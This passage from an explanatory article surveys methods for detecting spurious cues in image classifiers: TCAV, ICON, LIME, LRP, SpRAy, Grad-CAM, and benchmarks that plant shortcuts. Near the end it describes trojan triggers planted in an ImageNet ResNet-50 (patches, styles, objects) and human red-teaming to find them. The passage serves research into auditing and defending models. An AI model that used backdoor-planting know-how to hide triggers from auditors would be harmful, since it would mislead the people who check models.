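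Say that five arm vectors score 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and five random vectors score 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. The averages are 0.80 and 0.50, and

t = 0.30 / √(0.00625/5 + 0.05625/5) ≈ 2.7

where 0.00625 and 0.05625 are the variances of the two groups. The standard t-test gives a probability of about 0.03, which passes the usual threshold of 0.05. It would fail if the researcher had tested three concepts, because the usual correction divides the threshold by three. The textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* recommends such a correction. It also advises checking the assumptions of the test, one of which is that both groups vary equally, and in this example they clearly don't.

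In the original experiments, "dotted" got a high score for "zebra" at one layer of GoogLeNet, but the check ruled it out. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" always scored highest.

However, all the arm vectors in this test come from the same 30 pictures of arms, and only the random pictures change. A low probability makes it unlikely that the result is due to which random pictures were used, but it could still be due to a poor choice of arm pictures.

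### What the score adds to the 2015 pictures

In 2015, Google's researchers noticed arms in generated pictures of dumbbells. Kim and colleagues chose the arm as the concept to test beforehand, then ran a test that could have come out negative. They also measured the network's response on real photographs of dumbbells, so their result doesn't depend on images generated by pushing the logit to an extreme.

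"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" gives some evidence that TCAV scores track what a network uses. The researchers wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them, varying how often the captions were wrong. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how far each network depended on the picture itself. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, while for cucumbers this varied between networks. The TCAV scores closely followed the pattern for both classes.

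The score matched an actual error in a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. A sign typical of moderate cases scored high for the mild grade, and the network often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. The dumbbell result can't be compared with errors in this way because nobody reported how the two networks labelled dumbbells on a rack.

The TCAV score can't replace that test either. In the three toy classifiers that shared a generated picture, an arm added 3, 6 or 2 points to the dumbbell score. If the vector points exactly along the arm feature, S(x) equals 3, 6 or 2 for every photograph, and all three classifiers get a TCAV score of 1. A classifier in which an arm added a hundredth of a point would also get a 1. The TCAV score therefore doesn't measure how large the effect is or show whether an arm alone is enough for the label.

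It can also miss a dependence altogether. Suppose a network's dumbbell score is ten times the smaller of d and a, the amounts of dumbbell and arm in the picture. Without an arm, the dumbbell score is zero. But in a photograph with d = 0.6 and a = 0.9, adding slightly more arm doesn't change the dumbbell score, so S(x) is zero. If most dumbbell photographs show the arm more clearly than the dumbbell, the arm gets a low score.

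### What else an arm vector can contain

The vector separates the 30 pictures of arms from the other pictures by whatever differs between them, which may be skin, hands or the inside of a gym. appliedAI TransferLab's *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, a short review of the method, gives the example of a vector meant to represent "male" that instead represents a person in a suit because the counterexamples were badly chosen.

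With two activations, one for arms and one for gym equipment, the error is easy to calculate. If somebody took the arm pictures in gyms, they may differ from random pictures equally in both activations, and the vector is about (0.71, 0.71). Now suppose the network ignores arms and adds 2 points to the dumbbell logit for each unit of gym equipment. Then

S(x) = 0.71 × 0 + 0.71 × 2 = 1.42

for every photograph, and "arms" gets a score of 1 in a network where arms have no effect. The random vectors wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the gym really does influence the network.

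Adding pictures of gyms without people to the counterexamples would remove the gym from the vector, and adding pictures of legs and faces would remove most of the skin. Hands are harder to remove because most pictures of arms include them.

For the dumbbell comparison, Kim and colleagues used relative vectors, which they fitted using pictures of the other concepts instead of random pictures. This removes whatever the concepts have in common, but it makes the score for one concept depend on the others too. A vector from "lamp" to "arms" can raise the dumbbell logit because arms count in favour of a dumbbell or because lamps count against one.

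### Different example pictures give different vectors

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much the vectors depend on the example pictures. For a network that recognizes 365 kinds of scene, they fitted two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one using ADE20k and the other using Pascal, both public collections of labelled photographs. They compared the two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

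The average was 0.078. For "bag" it was 0.006, and for "rock" it was slightly negative. The linear classifiers worked well. Given one picture with the concept and one without, they ranked the one with the concept higher more than 85% of the time on average. So a layer can have many directions that distinguish pictures with bags from pictures without, and the example pictures determine which one the fit returns. Two such vectors may still produce similar TCAV scores, but this isn't guaranteed.

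Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is a difference in what the collections contain. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. They advise choosing example pictures that resemble the network's training data. For the dumbbell, this advice conflicts with the previous point, because arms in ImageNet photographs usually appear with hands, faces and sports equipment.

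A second doubt concerns the order in which a network learns things. Explaining "dumbbell" by "arms" suggests the network first recognizes an arm and then uses it to recognize a dumbbell. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. In one case, an explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". If the same is true of arms, the network may be responding to something simpler, such as a long patch of skin next to dark metal.

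Researchers also have to think of a concept before they can test it. The arm was an obvious candidate in 2017 because Google's pictures had already shown it. Few people would have thought to collect pictures of floor tiles, which *SpurLens* reported as a dumbbell cue in newer models. A list of unintended concepts that all fail the test is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the intended one.

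### Separating concepts that occur together

According to Kim's slides, TCAV gives the importance of a concept "if and only if your network learned about it". *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) disputes this kind of claim for all methods that fit one concept at a time. If a network relies on one concept, anything correlated with it in the audit pictures can appear important too. A TCAV score uses the derivative of the network's output, but the derivative is taken along a vector that correlation has already affected, as in the gym example.

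Their alternative considers all the concepts together. People first annotate a set of pictures for every concept on a list, and the correct class goes on the list as well. H is a table of activations at one layer, with a row for each picture, and C is a table of the annotations for the same pictures. After putting all columns on the same scale, a procedure called partial least squares finds the weights u and v, each of length 1, that maximize

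Cov(Hu, Cv)

The procedure finds the combination of activations and the combination of concepts that vary together most strongly. It then subtracts what each combination accounts for and repeats, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total association.

Next, ICON divides the variance of each blend of activations among the concepts. Correlated concepts overlap, and the data don't determine which concept the overlap belongs to, so Rane and colleagues assign it by convention. The concept with the largest weight is credited with all the variance it can explain, and each later concept, in order of weight, only with what it adds to those before it. If an activation follows gym equipment exactly, and arms have a correlation of 0.6 with gym equipment, then arms alone would explain 0.6², or 36%, of the variance, but ICON credits gym equipment with 100% and arms with nothing. Variance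 that the listed concepts together don't explain remains as a separate share, and a large share is a warning that the list may be missing something.

Rane and colleagues tried this on skin-cancer classifiers by adding a picture of a microscope lens to some of the photographs. They trained one network without the lens, so it could not have learned to rely on it. They then tested that network on sets of pictures in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The share that ICON assigned to the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the share from a linear probe rose to as much as 12% and the scores from two kinds of concept vector stayed high. In networks trained with the lens on increasing proportions of melanomas, up to 90%, the share that ICON assigned to it at the output rose from about 0% to 43%.

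ICON was also tested in simulations where the true importance of every concept was known. On a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (complete disagreement), its error in the layer before the output was 0.22, which is still sizeable but clearly better than the 0.39 of the best of seven other methods.

The convention reduces false alarms, but it can hide a real dependence when two concepts nearly always occur together, as dumbbells and arms do. The invented test set of 1,000 pictures shows how. Applying ICON's allocation to the final answers of the four rules, with the correct label and the arm as the two concepts, gives these shares:

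| Rule | Correct label | Arm | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| dumbbell | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| arm | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| either | 2% | 95% | 3% |
| both | 94% | 2% | 4% |

The "both" rule misses every dumbbell on a rack, yet the arm's share is only 2%, which an auditor could easily dismiss. The "either" rule recognizes every dumbbell but appears to make little use of dumbbells. The label and the arm have a correlation of 0.92 in these pictures, and whichever is slightly ahead is credited with nearly all of the overlap. An audit on pictures where dumbbells and arms often appear separately would divide the credit more fairly.

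ICON also shares some limits with concept vectors. It assumes that the network encodes each concept linearly, and it can't identify a concept that is missing from the list. Rane and colleagues recommend following it with a direct test, as they did for a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON's results suggested that the network relied mainly on sex. When they retrained the network on a subsample in which sex no longer predicted drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The smaller training set may explain part of the drop, but the network lost two thirds of its advantage over guessing, which fits ICON's result well.

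## Heat maps on huskies in snow and horses with a photographer's tag

A concept vector can only test a concept that somebody has thought of, but a heat map can reveal a cue that nobody suspected. It marks the parts of a photograph that contributed to the score for a given class, so such a cue can show up as a bright patch in an odd place.

To find out whether people would notice such a patch, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built a bad classifier. They picked 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies, with snow behind all of the wolves and none of the huskies. They trained a linear classifier on activations from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

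### Hiding patches of one photograph

Ribeiro and colleagues explained the predictions with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method they developed. It works on any classifier because it uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

LIME first divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies of the photograph, greys out a random subset of the patches in each, and records the probability that the classifier gives the class. Write z for one of these copies and z′ for the list of ones and zeros that records which patches are visible in it. The last step is to fit a linear model g, which has one coefficient per patch, by minimizing

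Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²

where f(z) is the classifier's probability and the sum runs over all the copies. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gets smaller as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, so the copies that differ least from the original count most. The constant σ sets how quickly the weight falls.

A patch with a large positive coefficient raises the probability when it is visible. LIME keeps only a limited number of patches, ten in an example with Inception, and highlights them. For a husky that the bad classifier had called a wolf, the highlighted patches showed snow.

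Hiding patches in random combinations (about ten minutes per photograph for Inception) takes longer than hiding them one at a time, but it can detect patches that testing single patches would miss. If either of two patches is enough for the label, hiding just one of them changes nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues saw this with decision trees, where removing a single feature often had no effect.

They also point out two weaknesses. The classifier may behave so irregularly, even under small changes to the photograph, that no linear model describes it well. And some cues aren't in any patch. If a classifier labels every sepia-toned picture "retro", no list of visible and hidden patches can explain why.

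### What the students noticed

The team showed ten of the bad classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky in snow, labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority vote whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

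| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but there was no control group that looked at the ten photographs twice without explanations, and being asked the same question again is itself a hint. The students also never saw explanations for a classifier that had learned the right features. Some of them might have distrusted that classifier too if its heat map had included a bit of background.

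An experiment with text did compare two classifiers. One had learned to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism partly by words in the message headers, such as "Posting". The other had trained on a version of the posts without many of these words. The first was more accurate on the ordinary test (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages from elsewhere (57.3% against 69.0%). After seeing explanations of a few predictions, people recruited online who weren't experts in machine learning usually picked the second as the better one for real use, though they would have picked the first if they had gone by test accuracy.

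### A tag in the corner

Researchers had used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, for years to compare classifiers, and nobody had planted a fault in it. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on the collection's 20 classes. One was a neural network first trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that isn't a neural network. It collects statistics about small local patterns, both for the whole picture and separately for seven regions of it, and passes them to a linear classifier.

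The network and the Fisher vector classifier did almost equally well on "horse", with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it. The close result was unusual, since across all classes the network led by 72% to 60%. The heat maps showed why. On a typical horse photograph, the network's map covered the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's map was brightest in the bottom left corner, where there was a small copyright tag.

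Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues studied the case further in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and these came from the same online collection of horse pictures. The researchers compared the classifier to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

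They suggest two reasons why only the older classifier learned the tag. It uses separate statistics for each region of the image, so it can easily put weight on one corner. It also had only the small PASCAL training set to learn from, while the network had already been trained on ImageNet pictures of horses and zebras.

### Dividing up the score

The heat maps in both studies came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LIME changes the photograph and watches the output. LRP leaves the photograph alone, starts from the score and works back through the classifier, dividing the score among the inputs of each layer. Its conservation rule requires that nothing is lost or added on the way, so that the relevances R_p of all the pixels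 add up to the score:

Σ_p R_p = f(x)

In the basic version, each neuron j divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Input i, with activation a_i and weight w_ij, receives

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_h a_h w_hj) R_j

where h runs over all the inputs of neuron j.

Suppose a picture has two regions, a tag and a horse, each with an activation of 1, and a model has two neurons. Neuron A adds 3 times the tag's activation to the horse's, which gives 4. Neuron B doubles the horse's activation, which gives 2. The score is B plus twice A, or 10. Tracing the score backwards assigns 8 points to A and 2 to B. A's 8 points split 3 to 1, so the tag receives 6 and the horse 2. B's 2 points all go to the horse. The totals are 6 for the tag and 4 for the horse, which still add up to 10.

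In this example, removing the tag would lower the score by 6, as the map indicates, because the neurons only add. A small change to the network can make the map differ from the effect of removal. Suppose A subtracts 3 from its total and outputs zero if the result is negative, and the score counts A 8 times instead of twice. With both regions present, A outputs 1 and the score is again 10. The formula above ignores the subtracted constant, so the map still gives 6 to the tag and 4 to the horse. But removing the tag now lowers the score to 2, while removing the horse lowers it to 0, so the horse matters more to the score even though the tag is brighter on the map.

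The conservation rule doesn't determine a single map either. Bach and colleagues give an example of a rule that conserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the score, even inputs that counted against the class. Researchers therefore choose among several versions. For the Fisher vector classifier, the best maps in *Analyzing Classifiers* came from a version that slightly violates conservation to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero.

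Inputs with negative relevance, meaning those that count against a class, can be informative. The Fisher vector classifier recognized boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture. On its heat maps, boats below the horizon often had negative relevance because they covered the water.

### Clustering the maps

A person has to look at every heat map, and someone who looks at a few dozen can easily miss a cue that appears in one in five photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heat maps of a whole class into groups.

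SpRAy shrinks each map to a small grid, 20 × 20 in their main experiments, and links it to the maps most similar to it. Let W be the table of links, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, and let D be a table with each map's number of links on its diagonal. The program computes the eigenvalues of

L = D − W

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links to each other, so the researcher looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump, and then inspects the groups.

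Clustering the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps for "horse" produced four groups. The heat was on the horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and other riding competition equipment in another. In the remaining two it was on the photographer's tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. These groups did not appear when the researchers clustered the photographs themselves or the network's heat maps. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) later extended the method by plotting the clustering results as points on a plane, where a person can look for separate clumps.

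SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they examined heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network's input had to be square, so the team had filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this often produced plain bands of blue, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Filling the strips with random noise instead lowered the aeroplane score most, and filling them with sky blue lowered it least. In photographs without an aeroplane, sky-blue strips raised the score. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplane.

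Both discoveries involved a cue that appears in only some of the photographs, always in the same place. An arm holding a dumbbell can enter the picture from any side, so the heat maps that highlight it may not form a group. If nearly every dumbbell photograph contains an arm, there may also be no group without arms for comparison.

### Removing the tag and pasting it elsewhere

Lapuschkin and colleagues directly tested what the heat maps suggested by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it detected one after they added the tag.

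The second result shows that the tag is a harmful spurious feature, since it triggered the label with no horse in the picture. The meadow may also have contributed to the label, since horses are common there. Both results come from individual examples, and the study doesn't report how many photographs changed label.

Comparing accuracy across groups of photographs supports the same conclusion. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in photographs with a tag than in those without, while the tag made little difference to the network. For hurdles, however, accuracy alone was misleading. Both classifiers did better on horses with hurdles, which suggests that both used the hurdle, but the network's heat maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees and nothing on the hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the network was responding to horses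 photographed from the front in mid-jump.

### Grad-CAM

Many later studies of spurious features use Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a set of grids, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Write A^k for the k-th grid and y for the logit of the class. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the logit over the Z positions in a grid to get a weight for that grid, then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

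α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij

map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

This takes one run through the network and part of a run back, so it is much faster than hiding patches. The map is coarse, 14 × 14 squares in the networks they used, and is stretched to fit the photograph.

Selvaraju and colleagues used heat maps to examine a network trained to tell doctors from nurses, with 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The team then counted the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the total number of pictures the same, and accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%.

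### Reading a highlighted hand

The doctor example also shows how much a person has to add to a heat map. The map marked the head but didn't show whether the network was using the face, the haircut or the nurse's cap. The researchers came up with the idea that gender was the problem, then supported it by counting pictures and retraining the network.

If a heat map for "dumbbell" is brightest on the hand that grips it, the network may be using the hand as evidence, or it may be responding to the short piece of bar between the fingers and the weights. The map may not distinguish the two, because one square of a 14 × 14 map can easily cover both the hand and the handle. Bach and colleagues measure context by dividing the average relevance per pixel outside the box drawn around an object by the average inside it. Their measure wouldn't help here, because a box around a held dumbbell contains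 the hand, so the hand would count as part of the object.

Even if the heat is certainly on the arm, the map leaves open what the classifier would do without it. The three toy classifiers from the discussion of Google's pictures make this easy to check. Treat the dumbbell and the arm as two patches, record 1 when a classifier gives the label "dumbbell" and 0 when it doesn't, and fit LIME's linear model with a constant term and equal weights for all four versions of the picture:

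| | Needs the arm | Accepts the arm alone | Counts the arm as extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both visible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arm hidden | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dumbbell hidden | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Coefficient of the dumbbell** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Coefficient of the arm** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first two classifiers get the same heat map, though one misses every dumbbell on a rack and the other labels bare arms as dumbbells. Weighting the four versions by their distance from the original changes the size of the coefficients, but the arm and the dumbbell still get equal coefficients in both classifiers. The third classifier's heat map shows no heat on the arm, although the arm adds 2 points to the score. The four recorded answers distinguish all three classifiers, but LIME loses this information when it condenses the answers into one number per patch.

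A heat map that highlights the dumbbell itself doesn't guarantee that the classifier has learned the concept either. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". The map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. They present this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means that a map can highlight the right object for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability.

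They also compared their heat maps with the effect of covering patches of the image, using 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was higher than for the older methods they tried, but low enough that covering a bright region may have little effect. Later researchers tested more systematically whether heat maps can be trusted by planting shortcuts in the training pictures.

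## Planted shortcuts as a test of the explanation methods

When a heat map highlights an arm, researchers usually can't check whether it is right, because they don't know what the network relies on. They can create a case where they do know by adding an artificial cue to the training pictures of one class and training a network until it depends on that cue. They then test whether an explanation method, or a person using one, finds the cue.

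*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of features that a correct explanation might identify: those that determine the label and those that influence the model's prediction. These tests are about the second kind. If a network recognizes arthritis by the hospital's tag on the X-ray, a heat map that highlights the tag is correct, even though the tag has nothing to do with arthritis.

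### Earlier checks

An early check, from 2018, needed no planted cue. Researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and found that some heat maps hardly changed. A network with random weights can't recognize a dumbbell, so a map that stays nearly the same can't explain how the trained network recognizes one. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to methods, such as guided backpropagation, that keep only positive values as they work back through the network. This makes their maps nearly independent of the upper layers.

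In 2020, researchers ran a set of debugging tests, including one in which they planted backgrounds in pictures of dog breeds. Heat maps could show that a network relied on the background, but the researchers already knew about the background, and people who used the maps still struggled to diagnose faulty networks.

MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* describes a stricter test by Yilun Zhou and three colleagues, including Marco Tulio Ribeiro, one of the inventors of LIME. They first weakened every link between the original pictures and their labels, then added a change that revealed the label, such as a watermark or a blurred region. A network that still classified the pictures with high confidence had to be using the change, so a heat map should have assigned nearly 100% of the importance to it. No method came close to that, and most barely reached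 the 50% that a random map would get. Some did worse in places.

The methods were also worse at showing that a network was responding to the absence of a watermark. A classifier that needs an arm to recognize a dumbbell would pose the same difficulty. It would miss a dumbbell on a rack because the picture has no arm, and a heat map has nowhere to mark a missing arm.

### A tag, stripes and a blur

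Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations help when the user doesn't know what the cue is. They used three image collections: hand X-rays (12,282 for training), sorted into five stages of development from infancy to after puberty; knee X-rays (5,778 for training), sorted into five grades of arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. They trained a small six-layer network and a ResNet-50.

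They planted one of three cues in a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked the "pre-puberty" class. To check that a network had learned the cue, they took pictures that it did not assign to the marked class, added the cue and counted how many changed. For cue c and class j, the score is

SC = P( f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

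where f(x) is the label that the network gives to picture x. They called a network "spurious" if the score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

This check misses the "both" rule, as does any test for cues that trigger a label by themselves. In the invented set of 1,000 pictures, a network using that rule would score below 0.01 and be classed as normal, so a heat map that correctly highlighted the arm would count as a false alarm. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that their normal networks may rely on cues other than the three they tested.

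For heat maps, they compared four methods based on gradients, using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The ideal map highlights only the cue. These are results for the tag:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands with tag: spurious network and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
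| Hands with tag: normal network and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Hands without tag: spurious and normal networks | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Dogs with tag: spurious network and ideal map | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs with tag: normal network and ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The first row shows that the maps of the spurious networks resemble the ideal, but the maps of normal networks, which the tag hardly ever influenced, resemble it almost as much. For dogs, a normal network's plain gradient map was closer to the ideal (0.76) than a spurious network's (0.71). Someone who saw the tag highlighted in a map would therefore have learned very little about which kind of network they had.

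Guided backpropagation has the highest score in every row. It matched the ideal map best, but it also gave the most false alarms, and its maps of untagged hands were much the same for both kinds of network. One would expect this from a method whose maps hardly depend on the upper layers.

The third row is meant to represent a user who has only pictures without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. There is some room to dispute this, because three of the methods had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own scale, so these methods did produce different maps for the two kinds of network. But two normal networks trained from different random seeds might also produce different maps, and a user with a single network has nothing to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, against Adebayo and colleagues, that some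 explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. But it also relies on comparing explanations from spurious and non-spurious networks, which a user with a single network cannot do.

All four methods failed on the blur. Even on blurred pictures, the maps of spurious networks had a similarity to the ideal of only 0.13 to 0.35.

### Concept scores and influential training pictures

Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV to test the second family of methods, concept activation. A radiologist marked the parts of the hand that doctors inspect to judge its age, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and the researchers tested these concepts along with the planted cues. When they tested for the planted cues, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. It also gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When they tested only the medical concepts, the scores for a spurious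 network were statistically indistinguishable from those for a normal one, so they did not reveal that a network was using the tag.

They also tried an automatic version that cuts pictures into segments and treats them as candidate concepts, so nobody has to think of the cue. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

The third family ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction. The influence of training picture x_i on test picture x_t is

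I(x_t, x_i) = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_i)

where ℓ is the error on a picture, ∇ is its gradient with respect to the network's weights, and H describes how the average training error curves around the current weights. The formula estimates how the error on x_t would change if x_i counted slightly more in training. Since this is hard to compute for a large network, Adebayo and colleagues applied it to a simpler linear model that they had trained to imitate the network.

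When the test picture had the planted cue, more of the top-ranked training pictures had it too, so a user who chose a tagged X-ray and looked for tags would find them. A common quality measure for such rankings, the share of top-ranked pictures that belong to the test picture's class, also rose. A user who relied on that measure would have thought the spurious network was better.

### Telling people what to look for

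Two hundred people then judged dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and left the other group uninformed. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
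|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who knew about the cues and had concept scores rated the spurious network below the midpoint. In the uninformed group, no type of explanation led people to clearly reject the spurious network, but heat maps and concept scores lowered its median rating from 4 to 3 while leaving the normal network's at 4. Influential training pictures produced a median of 3 in every condition, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the networks apart. The medians are also crude. Among people who knew about the cues but had no explanations, the spurious network was rated higher than the normal one.

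A misleading explanation can also be worse than none. In experiments reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people studied five examples of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its answers on seven new pictures. Those who were also given uninformative explanations predicted less well than those who saw only the examples.

### A watermark that stands out

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the false alarms. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. One had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, one had it on half of each, and one had no watermarks.

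Networks trained on the first version had clearly learned to use the watermark. The researchers scored each network on how well it ranked dogs above cats, with 100 being perfect and 50 being chance. These networks scored 92.3 on pictures with the same pattern of watermarks as in training, but 79.0 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained on the second version scored about 89 on all three kinds of test picture.

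The heat maps hardly reflected this difference. In all five versions of the methods tested, the maps highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it, even when no training picture had contained one. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance fell on that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue to the class during training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any information from the network.

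Some of that highlighting may be legitimate, because a network may need to detect a watermark in order to discount it and recognize the fur underneath. The networks trained without watermarks also did slightly worse when half of the test pictures had one (87.1 against 89.8), so the watermark did affect their output. And Clark and colleagues ignored the sign of the importance values, which could have shown whether the watermark counted for or against a dog. Even so, users can't tell from a highlighted watermark whether the network has learned a shortcut.

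This matters for the photographer's tag on the horse pictures because Clark and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation with the same settings as Lapuschkin and colleagues. A bright tag on the heat map would be weak evidence on its own, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also confirmed by editing photographs that the classifier relied on the tag.

### Triggers hidden in an ImageNet network

Methods that generate pictures, like the one Google used in 2015, could in principle reveal a cue that is missing from the user's photographs, whereas heat maps need pictures that contain it. Casper, Li and colleagues tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong label, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

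Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network classify a picture as "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as the texture of jellybeans. The other four were ordinary objects already in the photographs. If a photograph contained a fork, for example, its training label became "cicada". The patches and styles each appeared in about one training picture in 3,000. After training, they changed the network's label in 82% to 100% of test pictures, while the objects did so in 31% to 43%.

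Casper and colleagues first tested 16 heat-map methods on an easy version of the task, using pictures that already contained a patch. Most struggled to locate the patch better than an edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture, consistently beat the edge detector.

They then made ten pictures per trigger with each of nine generating methods and showed them to people, 100 for each method, who picked the trigger from eight options. Guessing would give 12.5%. The first three columns below average their results over the four triggers of each kind:

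| Pictures shown | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization of the class, built from wave patterns | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualization of the class, drawn by a small network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Feature visualization of inner units, wave patterns | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualization of inner units, small network | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
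| TABOR, a method for recovering trojans | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Patches from an image generator, adjusted one at a time | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Patches from a retrained image generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Natural pictures that resemble successful patches | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Two methods that generate a picture by maximizing the class score got 12% and 37%, depending on how they represented the picture. Results varied widely even with the better method, where 83% of people identified the fork but only 4% identified a donut. So a generated picture that shows no cue is weak evidence that the network hasn't learned one.

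The results for objects, which are the most relevant to arms, are encouraging. Four in five people identified the object when they could see all the pictures, but they chose from a list of eight, which is easier than thinking of the answer. Casper and colleagues note that people may also pick the right option because a meaningless picture happens to resemble it. They suspect this happened with TABOR, whose pictures were essentially noise.

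### Secret triggers

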